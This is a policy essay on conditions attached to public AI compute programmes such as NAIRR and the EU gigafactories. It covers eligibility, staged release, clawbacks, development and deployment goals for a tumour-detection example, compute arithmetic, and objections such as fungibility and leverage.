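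Teams that receive an award have modest obligations. Under the first call, they had to send short updates after one and three months and a three-page report at the end. NAIRR published each team's name and a project summary. The instructions also stated that all results "must be open and publishable", and they referred anyone who expected to produce commercial intellectual property to the organisation supplying the computers. A later version, which the funding directory Granted AI copies, replaces that sentence with an expectation that teams will publish their results and share everything else they produce "to the extent possible". The new wording covers more kinds of output, perhaps including data and models, but makes it easier for a team to withhold them.

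The NSF's ACCESS programme, which allocates time on research computers in many scientific fields, has clearer powers of enforcement. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* limits users to the work described in their approved request and lets the organisations that grant access suspend or end it. Computing time is for open research that users intend to publish. If a team approved for tumour research used its time to train a commercial chatbot, the operator could close its account.

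The two most common conditions in the countries Davies and Vipra studied are publication and the use of particular licences, which set out how others may use the results. Few programmes ask for a share of profits or limit later commercial use, and Davies and Vipra think this is because most of the work is basic research, far from any product. In every programme in the table that already has terms for users, the conditions concern who gets the computing, what they may do with it or whether they publish. None requires a team to show that a hospital, business or public agency later used what it made.

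Governments can also impose conditions on AI developers outside compute programmes, when they buy finished AI services. California State University has contracts with OpenAI worth about $56 million that run through 2029, according to CalMatters' *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). The contracts forbid OpenAI to use students' data to train its models.

### Who benefits

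Davies and Vipra found that most public compute programmes mainly serve researchers and underserve wider public uses. For example, a hospital trust that wanted to run a model every day would usually be a poor fit for a scheme that awards a few months of computing for a publishable experiment. Government agencies often need computing for one practical job, under strict rules about security and data.

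Their evidence consists of documents, two expert discussions and interviews with more than 20 people who design, run or scrutinise such programmes. It is good evidence of whom the programmes are for, but less useful for measuring who benefits, because they did not count users or compare results. The finding may also become less true as Europe opens its AI factories and gigafactories to more companies. And research can serve the public well. The tumour model, for example, would count as research even if thousands of patients eventually benefited from it.

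If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, most of these programmes, by emphasising research, help with an early stage that is already fast. Ding's account of how countries gain from general-purpose technologies also suggests that widespread skills matter more than a few advanced projects. Davies and Vipra report that many potential users lack the expertise to run supercomputers at all, and NAIRR does fund training. Without such help, programmes can keep serving the same people who already know how to apply, which is why the new British systems have a simpler application process.

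California's public colleges want to run open-weight models on their own computers and share capacity over an existing 8,000-mile fibre network. CalMatters reports that about 20 community college districts and university campuses can already use AI computing through the network, and that the community colleges have asked the state for $21 million to develop their own system. An AI strategist at the University of California, San Diego thinks open-weight models are good enough for the vast majority of users, though some researchers may need commercial ones. A University of California spokesman replied that OpenAI's models are more advanced and do not require universities to build large data centres.

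Evaluations of results are scarce. The NSF says its pilot demonstrated demand and impact, and that it supported more than 800 research projects and thousands of people. Bruch counts about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states. These numbers are good evidence of demand, but they don't show what difference the computing made, because some teams might have found it elsewhere and others might have produced little. A better evaluation would compare teams that received computing time with similar teams that NAIRR turned away for lack of capacity, and check what each had published or built a few years later.

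### Public and private spending

The largest technology companies spend far more on computing than any of these programmes. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026).

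At $725 billion a year, the four companies spend about $2 billion a day. They would take 25 minutes to spend what NAIRR's operations centre will receive over five years, and six days to spend the maximum public contribution to Europe's gigafactories. The public sums in the table total about $20 billion, or ten days of the companies' spending, although some of the money covers seven years and much of it is not yet committed.

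The comparison exaggerates the difference in AI research, because the companies' total includes warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and most of their computers serve paying customers. Researchers also need less than the totals suggest. Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that most researchers and start-ups want small groups of chips for development. If a third of NAIRR's 900 teams were active at once, each could have about 17 of the programme's 5,000 chips, enough for many useful experiments.

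It is not enough to build a leading model. Nagar and Eaves put NAIRR's total speed at 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second. The time a training run takes is roughly

training time = total operations / (rated speed × share of that speed achieved)

Training the 400-billion-parameter model that would fall under the EU's heavier rules takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This would occupy the entire NAIRR system for about nine months if its chips achieved 40 per cent of their rated speed. NAIRR can help outsiders study and adapt advanced models, but conditions on its use would barely affect the companies that build them.

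The gigafactories might matter more to developers, since the Commission wants them to support the training of frontier models. But Europe will still depend on American suppliers. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware, so part of the money meant for technological sovereignty will pay for American chips. Europe is also a small customer beside the four companies, which limits the terms it can demand. Davies and Vipra add that governments weaken their position further when they insist on hardware made specifically for AI, because fewer companies can supply it.

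## Tying public compute to development and deployment goals

Public compute programmes mostly set rules on who may use the machines and whether users must publish. A government could also state what it wants people to build with the compute, who should use what they build, and what benefits that should bring. Its choice of goals would depend partly on what it expects AI to become.

### What each view would pay for

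If AI is a normal technology, most hospitals and small manufacturers need other things more than chips. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to invest in the complements of automation, things that become more valuable as machines do more of the work. Their examples include training for workers, open government data and a more reliable power grid. They expect companies to spend too little on training and open data because everyone shares the benefits.

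The OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence* makes a similar case for public bodies that help firms adopt AI. Few firms use AI so far, so others see few examples of it working. An adviser can pass on what the early adopters learned. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) points out that hospitals, town councils and small firms may need help with workflows, data and the law before shared compute is useful to them. A government that took this advice would name the uses it wanted, open its machines to many kinds of user and spend part of the budget on data, skills and evaluation. It would also fund the running of finished models, since a hospital needs that every day. The UK government has committed up to £2 billion to public compute by 2030 and plans to cover both training and running models.

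The superintelligence view leads to two opposite policies. Someone who accepts Aguirre's argument would refuse to fund any race towards more capable general systems, but could still support public compute for safety research and for narrow tools, such as software that reads medical scans.

Others want the government to win the race to AGI. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build it. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the model of the Apollo space programme, which was public and led by civilians, whereas the Manhattan Project was secret and had one military use. Each project cost about 0.4 per cent of American output a year, which by their estimate would be $100 billion today. Their AGI programme would pursue uses such as personalised education,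 health care and cyber defence. It would also fund safety research and local offices that help small businesses adopt AI.

Chessen and Martell want the United States to lead in AGI, but they reject the idea that it is a "wonder weapon" and expect it to behave like a general-purpose technology. They would therefore buy many of the same things as Narayanan and Kapoor, on a far larger scale. Their comparison with Apollo is weakened by the fact that AGI has at least eight competing definitions, whereas anyone could see whether Apollo had landed people on the Moon and brought them home. Without an agreed definition, the leaders of an AGI project could declare success early or never finish.

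*Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, a student essay from the Alexander Hamilton Society, proposes an industry-led national AGI consortium. Companies would match federal money, the government would pay as the consortium reached milestones, and Congress would have to renew the consortium every five years. It would arrange power supplies and shared computing and pay for research that no single company would fund, but it could not develop AGI products. The model is SEMATECH, a chip-making consortium that received about $870 million from the government and $863 million from its members. The essay credits SEMATECH with restoring American leadership in chips, but one success does not show that the same design would suit AGI. The proposed board would also have a private majority, which would let companies choose the goals for public money.

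The closest thing to a national project today is the Genesis Mission, whose founding order compares it to the Manhattan Project. Its budget is much smaller. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. But both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would provide at most about $468 million for mission-related work.

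The mission may also lack the complements that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that overall federal research funding was due to fall in 2027, and Mother Jones' *Trump calls on AI to speed up science* (2026) mentions cuts to studies of chronic disease and climate change. A laboratory that gains computing time but loses the people who run its experiments could discover less.

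### Turning an aim into two goals

Official aims are often too vague to serve as conditions. For instance, a June 2026 document from the Council of the EU describes a proposal whose aims include "adoption of cloud and AI across the public and private sectors". A single hospital buying a chatbot would count as adoption, so a condition with this wording would be hard to fail.

To make such an aim checkable, a government needs a development goal, which states what people are to build, and a deployment goal, which states who is to use it, for what and with what measured effect. The tumour researchers could agree to this development goal:

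*Within 12 months, the model finds at least 90 per cent of confirmed tumours in scans from three hospitals that supplied no training data. It raises false alarms on no more than 10 per cent of healthy scans. An independent laboratory runs the test.*

Without a limit on false alarms, a model could pass by flagging every scan. The test should take place in new hospitals because a tool can look accurate in its developer's own tests and fail elsewhere, as Epic's sepsis software did. The test also has to be large enough that a weaker model is unlikely to pass by chance. A model that finds only 85 per cent of tumours would pass about one time in ten if the test contained 100 tumours, but only about two times in a thousand if it contained 400.

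The deployment goal could be:

*Within two years of the test, ten public hospitals use the model on at least half of eligible scans. Patients there wait a fifth less time for a diagnosis than patients at similar hospitals without it, and doctors miss no more tumours.*

The comparison with other hospitals is needed because waiting times might have fallen anyway. This goal is also harder to impose on the researchers, who cannot order a hospital to use their model. The hospitals would have to sign the agreement too, and they would need money for installation and training.

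Even then, the tool might work as promised and save no time, because patients were really waiting for a surgeon. It would be unfair to punish the researchers for that, but the government should learn from it before paying for similar projects. *Who Can Change Course?* recommends that programmes report their failures as well as their spending and adoption figures, and that governments renew programmes based on evidence and independent review. The researchers would then have to run the trial honestly and publish the result, and the programme's budget would depend on whether its projects helped anyone.

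### The instruments

Governments have five main ways to attach such goals to public compute.

| Instrument | What it does | Example for the tumour project |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Decides who may apply | Only teams with a hospital that has agreed to test the result |
| Purpose limit | Restricts what recipients may do with the compute | Only training and testing models that read medical scans |
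| Staged release | Provides the compute in instalments, each after a check | A tenth at first, and the rest once a small model beats the hospital's present software |
| Reporting | Makes recipients disclose what they did and found | Compute used, test results and failures, every six months |
| Clawback | Recovers the value of the support after a breach | The team repays the market price of any time it spent on other work |

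Most of these are routine in other grants. Under the UK government's *Model Grant Funding Agreement*, a recipient may use a grant "solely for the Funded Activities". A longer UK government agreement (2025) has clauses on eligible spending, annual review, audit and clawback. The grant terms in Isambard's *Schedule 1* already require recipients to spend the money in line with its purpose and to disclose any other public funding for the same costs. Officials could therefore write a development goal into an ordinary contract, but a deployment goal would need more new work because it involves people outside the research team and results that appear after the computing has ended.

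Clawback works less well for compute than for money. Used compute cannot be returned, so the contract has to set a price for it in advance, and a bankrupt start-up will not be able to pay. Staged release protects the government better. If it provides the compute in ten equal instalments and checks progress before each one, it risks at most a tenth of the total between checks.

AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* recommends that clawbacks be automatic, proportionate to the breach and based on independent records, such as audited electricity bills, instead of companies' own statements. Automatic clawbacks help because officials may not want to admit that a project they chose has gone wrong. But these clawbacks suit misuse and false reports better than missed research goals. If teams had to repay the government whenever an experiment failed,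 they would propose only experiments sure to succeed.

### What a public cluster could train

The right purpose limit depends on what people can do with the machines. Suppose a government owns 10,000 accelerators, or specialised AI chips, each rated at 10^15 operations a second, and that training achieves 40 per cent of that speed. In 90 days, the whole cluster would perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

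where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The table shows how long the same cluster would take to reach three other totals.

| Total | FLOP | Time on the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold for presuming systemic risk | 10^25 | 29 days |
| Threshold in California's SB 53 | 10^26 | 289 days |
| Largest published estimate for any model, as of September 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | About 4 years |

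In a month, a public cluster of 10,000 chips could train a model that falls under the EU's heavier rules, but it could not compete with the leading companies. It would need four years to match a model from 2025, and in that time the compute behind leading models would grow about 250-fold at the slower of the rates that Sarma and colleagues give. Matching the 2025 model in 90 days would take about 160,000 chips. A public cluster of 10,000 is therefore a poor way to win a race to AGI, and opponents of the race have little reason to fear that it will produce the world's most capable model from scratch.

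However, the size of a compute allocation is a poor guide to what users can do with it, because they can start from an existing model. Further training of an open model with 400 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, by the formula used for the EU threshold. A hundred of the cluster's chips could do that in 17 hours, using less than 0.01% of its quarterly capacity. The resulting model would keep most of the original's abilities. In principle, a team given access to study tumours could instead turn an open model into a better hacking agent.

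A purpose limit that only capped the size of training runs would miss this. A team could also easily avoid it by splitting a large run across several allocations, unless the operator counted all work on the same model together. The limit should specify the activity and the finished system as well as the amount of compute. For the tumour project, it might allow any training of models that read scans but require separate approval for agents that can reach the internet. After the break-ins of 2026, a public operator would also want to approve those agents' sandboxes.

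Enforcement would still be imperfect. An operator can easily see how many chips a job uses but may have to inspect the code or data to learn what the job is for. GovAI (2023) suggested that compute providers check who their customers are, as banks must, but expected this to apply to only a handful of customers. Those checks would help with very large users but miss misuse that requires only a hundred chips for one night.

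### The case for conditions

The American railways show what can happen when a government pays for infrastructure and asks for too little in return. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) recounts their history after OpenAI's finance chief suggested, in remarks she later softened, that the government might guarantee the financing of AI infrastructure. The Pacific Railway Act of 1862 gave railway companies alternate one-mile sections of public land along their tracks and cheap 30-year loans. The railway raised the value of the land, so the companies profited again when they sold it. They also issued private bonds secured on the same assets as the government's loans.

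The government did attach the condition that the railways carry government freight and passengers cheaply. Farmers in towns with a single railway had no such protection. Shipping a ton of goods from one of these towns to a nearby city could cost twice as much as shipping it farther on a route where railways competed. In 1887, after decades of public anger, Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission and banned "undue or unreasonable preference or advantage".

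Brookings concludes that if taxpayers support private AI infrastructure, its owners should have to serve everyone on fair and equal terms. The history equally supports a narrower lesson, that conditions tend to help the people they name and that adding more conditions later is slow. In this case, the remedy came 25 years after the subsidy.

The comparison with railways is imperfect. Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, notes in *A critique of the call for public AI* that American public utilities have to be near their customers, whereas AI companies can build elsewhere. A chip cannot give its full speed to two jobs at once, so Brookings's description of computing capacity as something people can share without using it up fits data files but not chips. When chips are scarce, equal treatment does not settle who should go first, and a deployment goal deliberately favours some users over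 others. A government could ask for equal terms on computers that companies own with public help, and reserve named priorities for the machines or hours it pays for itself.

In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali uses the railways to make the related point that governments can apply familiar rules to AI without deciding whether it will become superintelligent. If three companies control about two thirds of the cloud computing market, legislators can forbid them from favouring their own AI products or, if necessary, make them separate their cloud and AI businesses.

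Another argument for conditions is that public investment in AI often has no clear purpose. In a 2024 essay on industrial policy, the AI Now Institute complained that American programmes treated advances in AI as progress and asked, "progress toward what?" It contrasted them with spending on green technology, which has the clear objective of addressing climate change. The criticism applies well to a programme judged by its number of chips and users. But the 2025 conditions on conduct would not set a purpose either. They would ban share buybacks, cap executives' pay at $5 million and require renewable power, among other things, but a company could comply with all of them and still train any model it liked.

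Advocates of public AI say more about what the money should produce. The Public AI Network (2024) wants AI that everyone can use free or at cost, that the public ultimately controls, and that has permanent funding, so it does not disappear when a grant ends. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that publishing a model is not enough if schools and charities cannot afford to adapt and run it. It therefore calls for public money to help adapt and run models, and calls on private companies to commit to openness and safety.

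Other proposals turn these principles into possible grant terms. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) recommends that publicly funded projects release their data, code and models under permissive licences, which it calls "public money, public AI". This is practical, since Switzerland's national supercomputing centre helped develop Apertus, a language model that anyone can download. Davies and Vipra suggest that users share their trained models but remain free to make commercial products later, and that regulators help set requirements for safety tests. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) would prioritise uses in the public interest, with published criteria and independent review. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) would put part of the royalties from discoveries made with state-funded compute towards funding the public computers.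 That could help pay for new machines, but a budget that depended on royalties would vary with a few lucky discoveries.

A requirement to release models suits the normal-technology view better than the superintelligence view, because a released model cannot be recalled. One compromise is to require release by default but let an independent tester block it if a model shows specified abilities, such as breaking into defended networks. A tumour detector, for example, would easily pass this test.

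### Objections and replies

Compute is fungible, meaning one unit can replace another. Suppose a company uses 300 chips for medical scans and 700 for advertising. The government lends it 300 more, for medical scans only. The company uses the borrowed chips for scans and moves its own 300 to advertising. It still uses only 300 chips for scans but now uses 1,000 for advertising, so taxpayers have in effect paid for the additional advertising.

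Something similar happened with American subsidies for chip factories. The law barred companies from using the subsidies to buy back their own shares, but they could still buy them back with other money. The AI Now Institute cites BAE Systems, which received a $35 million award during a multibillion-dollar buyback programme.

A condition on the company's total effort works better than one on the public chips alone. In the example, the company would have to use at least 600 chips for medical scans. It could still claim it had planned to cut its medical work, so the government would need records from before the application. The problem is smaller for universities and charities, which have few chips to move. This is a good reason to favour them, or to make large companies match public support with new spending of their own.

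People also game targets. If the deployment goal for the tumour model were based only on use, hospitals could meet it by running the model on every scan and ignoring the results. Chinese officials who must meet adoption targets have a similar reason to count installations. Goals should therefore be based on effects, and someone other than the recipient should measure them, using test data the recipient has never seen. The AI Now Institute would also apply subsidy limits to a parent company and all its subsidiaries together, so that a company could not avoid the limits by setting up new firms. These measures make cheating harder but raise the programme's cost, so they make most sense for the largest awards.

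Basic research raises a different difficulty, because scientists often cannot say what use a discovery will have. A team studying how a language model stores the idea of "red", for example, could not honestly promise that ten hospitals would use its findings. Hyperdimensional's *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure* calls attempts to legislate outcomes "almost always folly", especially while a general-purpose technology is spreading. It argues that governments should instead build computers for open research, so that people outside the leading companies can study how AI models work and how to control them.

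Such a team should have no deployment goal, but it could have a modest development goal, such as running a specified experiment and publishing the result whether or not it worked. A programme could reserve a fixed share of its compute for this kind of research, so that projects with obvious uses did not take it all. Stating a goal may also reveal that compute is the wrong thing to buy. GovAI pointed out that if the goal is to let academics examine leading models, giving them access to companies' existing models may be more direct.

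Conditions can also deter the people a programme wants to attract. Anecdotal evidence in SHAREing's *Discussion with AI community on barrier to adopting large shared resources* suggests that many AI researchers already avoid large shared computers, instead buying weaker machines or renting cloud time. One suspected reason is that most training material assumes the user has complete control of the machine. Extra paperwork would give them another reason to stay away. The Alexander Hamilton Society's essay attributes delays and higher costs in the chip subsidies to added policy requirements and existing permit rules.

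The reporting burden should therefore depend on the size of the award. CloudBank provides about $8,000 of computing per project. If a monthly report took one day of a researcher's time, at $400 a day, a year of reports would cost $4,800, more than half the value of the award. The 10,000-chip cluster provides 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, worth about $43 million at $2 per chip-hour. The same reports would cost about 0.01 per cent of that amount. The AI Now Institute's monthly reports are reasonable for a data centre but would be far too burdensome for a doctoral student.

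The objection about leverage is the hardest to answer. Public programmes are so small compared with the leading laboratories' own computing that threatening to withdraw support would hardly affect those laboratories. Companies have contributed $2.5 billion in computing and model access to the Genesis Mission, about five times what the Senate draft would provide, so the government depends on them at least as much as they depend on it. Lockwood adds that AI companies short of staff and chips have no reason to serve a government whose demands they find unrealistic.

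Governments can influence universities, start-ups and public bodies by attaching development and deployment goals to the public compute they need. To influence the largest companies, governments have to attach conditions to things those companies want more, such as tax exemptions, planning permission and connections to the power grid. Australia has begun to do this. *Australia puts tech giants on notice with tough new AI rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that data centre developers must help pay for new energy supplies and offer computing to Australian businesses, or their projects will lose priority for approval. A company could build in another country instead, so a government cannot demand much more than the site is worth to the company. A government that funded a national AGI project would have far more leverage. At $100 billion a year, its funding would equal about 14 per cent of the capital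 spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026.

### When conditions excuse a bad subsidy

The AI Now Institute warns against using its proposed conditions to justify more public funding for data centres or the technology industry. It wants Congress to first repeal or reduce the tax breaks and subsidies that AI companies already receive. The conditions would then apply to any remaining support.

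The warning is sound, because attaching a condition to a subsidy makes it easier to defend without making it better value. Suppose a state exempts a data centre from $500 million of tax, and in return the owner gives local universities computing time worth $20 million. If the company would have built there anyway, the state has given up $500 million in tax for computing time it could have bought for $20 million. Even if the exemption attracted the data centre, the state would need another $480 million in benefits to break even.

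The same test applies to a public cluster with excellent goals. A health ministry that wants faster cancer diagnoses should compare the cost of the cluster with the cost of buying an existing tool or hiring more radiologists.
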